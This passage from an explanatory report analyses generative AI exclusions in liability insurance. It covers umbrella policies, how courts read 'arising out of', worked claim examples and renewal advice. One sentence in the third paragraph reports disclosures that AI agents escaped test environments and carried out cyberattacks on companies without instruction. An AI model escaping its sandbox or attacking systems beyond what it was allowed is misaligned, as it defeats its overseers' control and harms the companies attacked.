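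His colleague Nick Studer, who runs Marsh Risk, said exclusions might cause confusion because in many cases AI only changes a risk that insurers already cover, and it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. For example, a builder may use a chatbot to plan a week's work during which a wall falls on a passer-by. Bad weather, weak bracing and a rushed crew could all have contributed, as they might have before chatbots existed. If the policy has the exclusion, the insurer and the builder also have to argue about whether the chatbot's plan was a cause.

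Studer was not certain that any AI risk is entirely new to insurance, while Lam describes exposures that nobody had contemplated. Studer is probably closer to the truth for most general liability claims, because a broken leg is a familiar loss whatever software helped to cause it. But familiar injuries can become more frequent, so insurers still have a pricing problem. Marsh also has a commercial interest, since its clients are the businesses that would lose cover.

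Saini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without instruction. These incidents help explain insurers' caution, but they are a weaker reason to exclude AI from a CGL policy, because the likely losses are disrupted business and stolen data, which the policy mostly doesn't cover.

An insurer could also tailor cover to each customer instead of attaching a standard exclusion. This suits a large company that can document its AI systems and pays enough premium to justify reviewing them. A standard exclusion, or none at all, is more practical for a small shop, because the cost of investigating its software could exceed any profit on the policy. Big "I" reports that Insuraviews expects the market to split in a similar way, with some insurers excluding AI completely and others restoring cover for AI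 use that a customer discloses and an auditor can check.

### Umbrella, businessowners and farm policies

An umbrella policy pays above the limits of the CGL policy and has its own exclusions, so a business can have AI cover in one and not in the other. Suppose a manufacturer has a CGL policy with a limit of $1 million and a $5 million umbrella, and only the umbrella excludes generative AI. If a court orders the manufacturer to pay $3 million for an injury that falls within the exclusion, the CGL policy pays $1 million and the manufacturer must pay the other $2 million.

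ISO announced its umbrella filings on 28 July 2025, 11 days after the general liability ones, with the same proposed date, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). By the end of August it had scheduled them for January 2026 in its second group of jurisdictions too. A separate, wider revision of the umbrella programme has the edition date 6 26. Sugrim (2025) lists 28 jurisdictions for that revision, some with a start date of 1 April 2027 and others with none, so those dates don't show when the earlier endorsements took effect.

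About 40% of the AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies. These policies also account for about 40% of exclusion filings on all subjects, according to the figures by line of business that Big "I" reproduces. The presenters inferred from the AI figure that insurers were protecting their highest layers of cover first and that ordinary liability policies would follow. But the share is no higher than usual, so it is poor evidence that umbrella insurers are more worried about AI than others.

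Verisk planned to add optional generative AI exclusions to two more ISO programmes. It expected to file a revision of the businessowners policy, which combines property and liability insurance for small firms, in the second half of 2026. It also planned a farm filing during 2026. After each filing, each state and insurer would still have to take the steps that followed the CGL filing. Verisk's plan for commercial vehicle insurance included optional exclusions for human trafficking and for assault or battery, but did not mention one for generative AI.

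## How the exclusion is applied to a claim

To decide whether an AI exclusion defeats a claim, an insurer or a court has five questions to answer, usually in this order:

1. Which AI endorsement, if any, does the policy for the relevant period contain?
2. Does the claim fall within Coverage A or Coverage B at all?
3. Does one of the policy's older exclusions already remove it?
4. Does the software meet the definition of generative AI?
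5. Did the injury or damage arise out of that software?

The exclusion matters only if the policy would otherwise have paid, so many AI claims fail before anyone has to apply its definition of generative AI. The standard CGL form, reproduced in full in AmGUARD's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024), limits "property damage" to physical injury to tangible property or loss of its use. Electronic data does not count as tangible property, and a separate exclusion removes coverage for most claims over lost or corrupted data. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the CGL policy probably pays nothing, with or without an AI endorsement.

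The policy usually didn't cover purely financial loss from bad AI output either. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* lists an erroneous project schedule among the AI risks that builders face. Suppose such a schedule delays a hotel's opening and the owner sues for lost bookings. Even if the owner calls the closed hotel a "loss of use", an older exclusion for delay in performing a contract would probably exclude the claim. The AI exclusion matters only if work done on the faulty schedule injures someone or damages property.

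A claim can also fail because Coverage A requires an accident. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* describes a ruling against Meta in which the court found no accident because the company had intended the design choices that maximised engagement. The law firm objects that it is unclear why courts should treat software differently from any other intentionally designed product, and notes that most courts ask whether the result was unexpected. But an insurer could make the same argument against a company that designed its chatbot to keep people talking, and might then not need the AI exclusion.

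### Who proves what, and who pays the lawyers

Generally, the policyholder has to show that a claim fits the coverage, and the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. In a dog-bite case, the South Carolina Court of Appeals repeated that the insurer must show a causal connection between the loss and the exclusion. An insurer relying on CG 40 47 therefore has to prove both that the software was generative AI and that the harm arose out of it. That may be difficult when nobody kept a record of what an employee asked a chatbot. But the standard policy requires the policyholder to cooperate with the investigation and authorise the insurer to obtain records, so the insurer can ask for the chat logs.

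The insurer has to decide whether to defend a lawsuit before the facts are proved. Under Florida law, it looks only at the complaint, the document that starts the suit. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated the rules in *Insoft v. Hiscox Insurance Co* (2026). The facts alleged in the complaint matter more than its legal labels, and any doubt favours the policyholder. If only some of the alleged facts fall within the coverage, the insurer must still defend the whole suit.

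If a complaint never mentions AI, an insurer in Florida will probably have to defend the policyholder even if it suspects that AI was involved. This helps policyholders, because a person who sues over a collapsed ceiling often doesn't know that software helped to design it. Claimants also have a reason to leave AI out, since the insurer may be the only party with enough money to pay them. Some other states let insurers use facts from outside the complaint.

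The same rule can hurt a policyholder when the complaint blames AI for everything. The insurer may be able to refuse a defence, even if AI turns out to have played no part, because that decision depends only on what the complaint alleges.

An insurer that doubts it has a duty to defend often defends under a "reservation of rights", a written warning that it may later refuse to pay. Under the standard form, the insurer pays defence costs on top of the policy limit. A Washington endorsement in AmGUARD's policy lets the insurer reclaim defence costs if none of the claims prove to be covered, but only costs incurred after it warned the policyholder in writing.

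### How courts read "arising out of"

Courts do not appear to have ruled on the ISO forms yet. Alana McMullin of Lathrop GPM told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no bellwether case, and in December Lyons still described coverage fights as "coming". The forms are new, and a ruling can come only after an injury, a lawsuit and an insurer's refusal to pay. For now, lawyers have to argue from older cases about guns, assaults and cars.

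Most states read "arising out of" broadly. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *Taurus Holdings, Inc. v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company* (2005), cities had sued Taurus, a gun maker, to recover what gun violence cost them in policing and medical care. Taurus's policies excluded injury away from its premises "arising out of your product". Taurus argued that the claims were about how it marketed and distributed guns. The court sided with the insurers, holding that "arising out of" is broader than "caused by" and needs only "some causal connection, or relationship". The insurer does not have to show proximate cause, the closer link that courts normally require before awarding damages.

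Even under the broad reading, the connection must be more than coincidence. The Florida court cited an earlier case in which two drivers fought a few minutes after a collision. The collision had made them angry, but the injuries from the fight did not arise out of the driving. Similarly, if a plumber's AI assistant books an appointment and the plumber then floods the kitchen, the AI's only connection to the flood is that it booked the visit.

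New York courts use a "but for" test. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing Ltd* (New York Court of Appeals, 1996), a woman assaulted in an apartment building sued the owner for managing it negligently. The policy excluded claims "based on" assault, and the court held that this meant the same as "arising out of". The exclusion applied because she would have had no claim but for the assault, even though the owner's negligence may also have caused her injuries. New York courts have since used the test to rule that an insurer did not have to defend any part of a suit over an assault by a bar manager.

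South Carolina reads "arising out of" narrowly in exclusions. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mut. Ins. Co* (1993), Jonathan McPherson had collided with a police car that an officer was using to block a fleeing prowler. He sued the city of Charleston for failing to train its officers, and the city's policy excluded injuries arising out of the use of its cars. The Supreme Court of South Carolina held that the phrase means "caused by" in an exclusion. The city still lost, because only the officer's driving connected the poor training to the injury.

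Courts in other states disagree about how broadly to read "arising out of". IRMI's *Arising Out Of*, a survey of rulings on the phrase, includes one from Kentucky that reads it broadly. The Florida court acknowledged that a minority of states had found the phrase ambiguous, including Indiana and North Carolina, where the cases concerned exclusions. Courts normally resolve ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, so two businesses with the same form and the same loss could get different results in different states.

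### When a loss has several causes

Few AI losses will have a single cause. Under *Mount Vernon*, the policyholder's own carelessness, such as failing to check a chatbot's answer, does not restore the coverage that the exclusion removed. *McPherson* is more favorable to policyholders, who can try to show that another cause independently led to the injury.

The best analogy for policyholders may be an older Florida appeal case discussed in *Taurus*. A shop delivered herbicide to a farmer who had ordered insecticide, and the farmer sprayed it on his tobacco and lost the crop. The court refused to apply a products exclusion because the loss arose from the shop's mistake and the herbicide was "merely the incidental instrumentality". A business could similarly argue that a person's bad decision caused the loss and that the chatbot was only the tool. The argument is weak in Florida, because the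 *Taurus* court treated the herbicide case as depending on its particular facts.

*Insoft* is more useful when a lawsuit alleges separate harms. In that case, a boy said that two classmates had bullied him and then tried to sexually assault him on a school trip. The trip's security firm had a professional liability policy that excluded claims arising out of sexual misconduct. The appeal court revived the case against the insurer because the complaint could be read as also alleging bullying that the sexual abuse had not caused. By the same reasoning, if a suit blames a builder for an AI-designed beam and also for a leaking pipe, the builder can expect the insurer to defend it against the whole suit and to cover the water damage.

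The court added that a related policy, which excluded suits arising "in whole or in part" from sexual misconduct, would have excluded coverage for all of the claims. The ruling is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but it shows that the words "in part" can greatly broaden an exclusion. ISO's AI forms do not include those words.

Two exclusions in the standard CGL policy have stronger wording than the AI exclusion. The war exclusion applies to injury "however caused, arising, directly or indirectly, out of" war, and the auto exclusion applies even if the claimant alleges negligent supervision or training. A policyholder can point out that the AI exclusion is in the same policy but has neither kind of wording. This comparison is better than one with a separate form that the business may never have had. But it is not decisive, because the exclusion in Charleston's policy applied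 even though that policy had no wording about negligent training either.

### Would a broad reading leave any cover?

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that makes coverage "illusory", meaning the policyholder has paid for protection that could almost never apply. If nearly every email, drawing and advertisement involves some generative AI, a policyholder can argue that a very broad reading of CG 40 47 would leave the CGL policy with little to cover.

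The argument has succeeded elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Recent Cases Consider Illusory Coverage Arguments* (2014) describes a Wisconsin appeal involving Zipcar, the car-sharing service. An endorsement extended Zipcar's excess policy to its customers while they drove, but another clause removed that coverage whenever they had other insurance. Zipcar's primary policy already insured those drivers, so the extension covered almost nothing, and the court found the coverage illusory.

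New York law makes it hard for a policyholder to have an exclusion struck down for removing too much coverage. In *Lend Lease (US) Constr. LMB Inc. v Zurich Am. Ins. Co* (2017), which concerned a tower crane damaged by Superstorm Sandy, the New York Court of Appeals upheld an exclusion because it did not "defeat all of the coverage" under the policy, according to the law firm Bressler (2017). An insurer can make the same argument about CG 40 47, because the policy still covers a claim by a customer who slips on a wet floor.

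Insurers can also reply that a business is free to buy the missing cover. The Florida court accepted a version of this reply in *Taurus*, where the gun maker could have bought optional product cover that exactly matched the exclusion. The reply is weaker for AI. Rosanes reported in August 2026 that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, replaces what the AI exclusions remove. On balance, a court is unlikely to strike out CG 40 47 as illusory, but the illusory-cover argument is a good reason to reject the broadest readings of the exclusion.

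### A fallen beam and a copied slogan

In a hypothetical case, a contractor removes a wall in a bookshop and uses a chatbot to help choose the steel beam that will carry the floor above. A supervisor approves the choice. After the job is finished, the beam gives way and causes $400,000 of damage to the building and the stock. The owner sues, and the defence costs $120,000. The contractor has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit and no deductible.

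The $400,000 does not include the price of a new beam, because the policy generally does not pay for damage to the contractor's own finished work. In this example, the policy has no exclusion for professional services such as engineering. If it had one, the contractor might have no coverage for a design error, whether a person or a chatbot made it.

| AI endorsement and outcome | Insurer pays | Contractor pays |
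|---|---|---|
| None | $520,000 | $0 |
| CG 40 48 | $520,000 | $0 |
| CG 40 47, but the exclusion does not apply | $520,000 | $0 |
| CG 40 47 applies, but the complaint never mentions AI | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| CG 40 47 applies, and the complaint blames AI for all the damage | $0 | $520,000 |

CG 40 48 makes no difference because it changes only Coverage B. Where the insurer pays only for the defence, the table assumes that the insurer defends to the end and cannot reclaim its defence costs. Under the Washington endorsement, an insurer that gave its written warning after the first $20,000 of costs could seek the remaining $100,000 from the contractor, which would bring the contractor's bill to $500,000. Suing the insurer over coverage would cost extra.

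Whether CG 40 47 applies depends on the facts and the state. If the chatbot suggested a beam that was too small, a Florida court would probably find enough of a connection between the chatbot and the collapse. In New York, the contractor could argue that the owner can prove the whole case by measuring the beam, whereas the woman in *Mount Vernon* could not prove hers without proving the assault. The insurer would answer that the beam would have been strong enough but for the chatbot. If the beam was the right size and a bad weld caused the collapse, the contractor should keep its coverage in any of these states.

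In the second example, a mattress shop asks a chatbot for a headline, gets a rival's slogan and publishes it on its website. The rival sues. Coverage B lists infringement of a slogan in the shop's own advertisement, and an older exclusion that removes most intellectual property claims doesn't remove this one. It does remove trademark claims, which the rival would probably also make. Even so, without an AI endorsement, the insurer would normally have to defend the whole suit. *What Every Lawyer Should Know About Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Risk* (Skidmore, 2026) cites several recent rulings of this kind, including one in 2025 over a company that allegedly copied the look of Vans shoes in its advertising.

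With either CG 40 48 or CG 40 47, the shop probably loses its cover because the chatbot wrote the infringing words. The insurer might still have to defend the shop if the rival doesn't explain in its complaint how the shop wrote the advertisement. An advertising agency would lose less cover, since the standard policy already excludes most Coverage B claims against businesses in advertising and publishing.

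### What a buyer can do at renewal

A buyer can start with the policy's list of forms and endorsements. AmGUARD's list is two pages long and mixes ISO's forms with the insurer's own, so a buyer would do well to read the titles as well as look for the numbers CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. The list also includes older exclusions, such as the one for professional services, that may matter more than the AI form.

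If the insurer won't drop CG 40 47, the buyer can ask for CG 40 48 instead. This is a good trade for a contractor or manufacturer, whose largest claims usually involve bodily injury or property damage, but it doesn't help a business that is mainly worried about claims over its advertising. The buyer can also try to negotiate the wording. Jones Day suggests removing "arising out of" or adding exceptions for incidental AI use or for bodily injury and property damage. The last exception would make CG 40 47 nearly the same as CG 40 48.

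The buyer should ask for the same terms in the umbrella policy. Lathrop GPM also recommends reviewing contracts with AI vendors, in which the vendor may promise to pay for losses its product causes. Skidmore warns that such a promise is worth little if the company making it has neither the money nor the insurance to keep it, and a vendor's own policy may exclude AI.

Specialist insurance is the remaining option. Big “I” names Armilla, Munich Re and Testudo as sellers of generative AI cover. It says Testudo's policy covers injury, property damage, defamation and infringement from AI output, as well as purely financial loss to others. But Testudo planned to insure only businesses that use other companies' AI, not those that develop AI or adapt a model into their own product.

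Testudo's policy is also "claims-made", so it generally covers only claims made while it is in force. A business that lets it lapse could have no cover for a lawsuit filed the following year over an earlier injury. Buyers should compare that condition, the limits and whether defence costs count towards them. Those who want to replace the cover that CG 40 47 removes should also check that the policy covers physical harm.

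*AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company helps underwriters price AI risk, as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately. Buyers have reason to be cautious about that prediction, because sellers of AI-specific policies gain when other insurers exclude AI. A business whose CGL and umbrella policies contain no AI exclusion may already have much of the cover a specialist would sell it.
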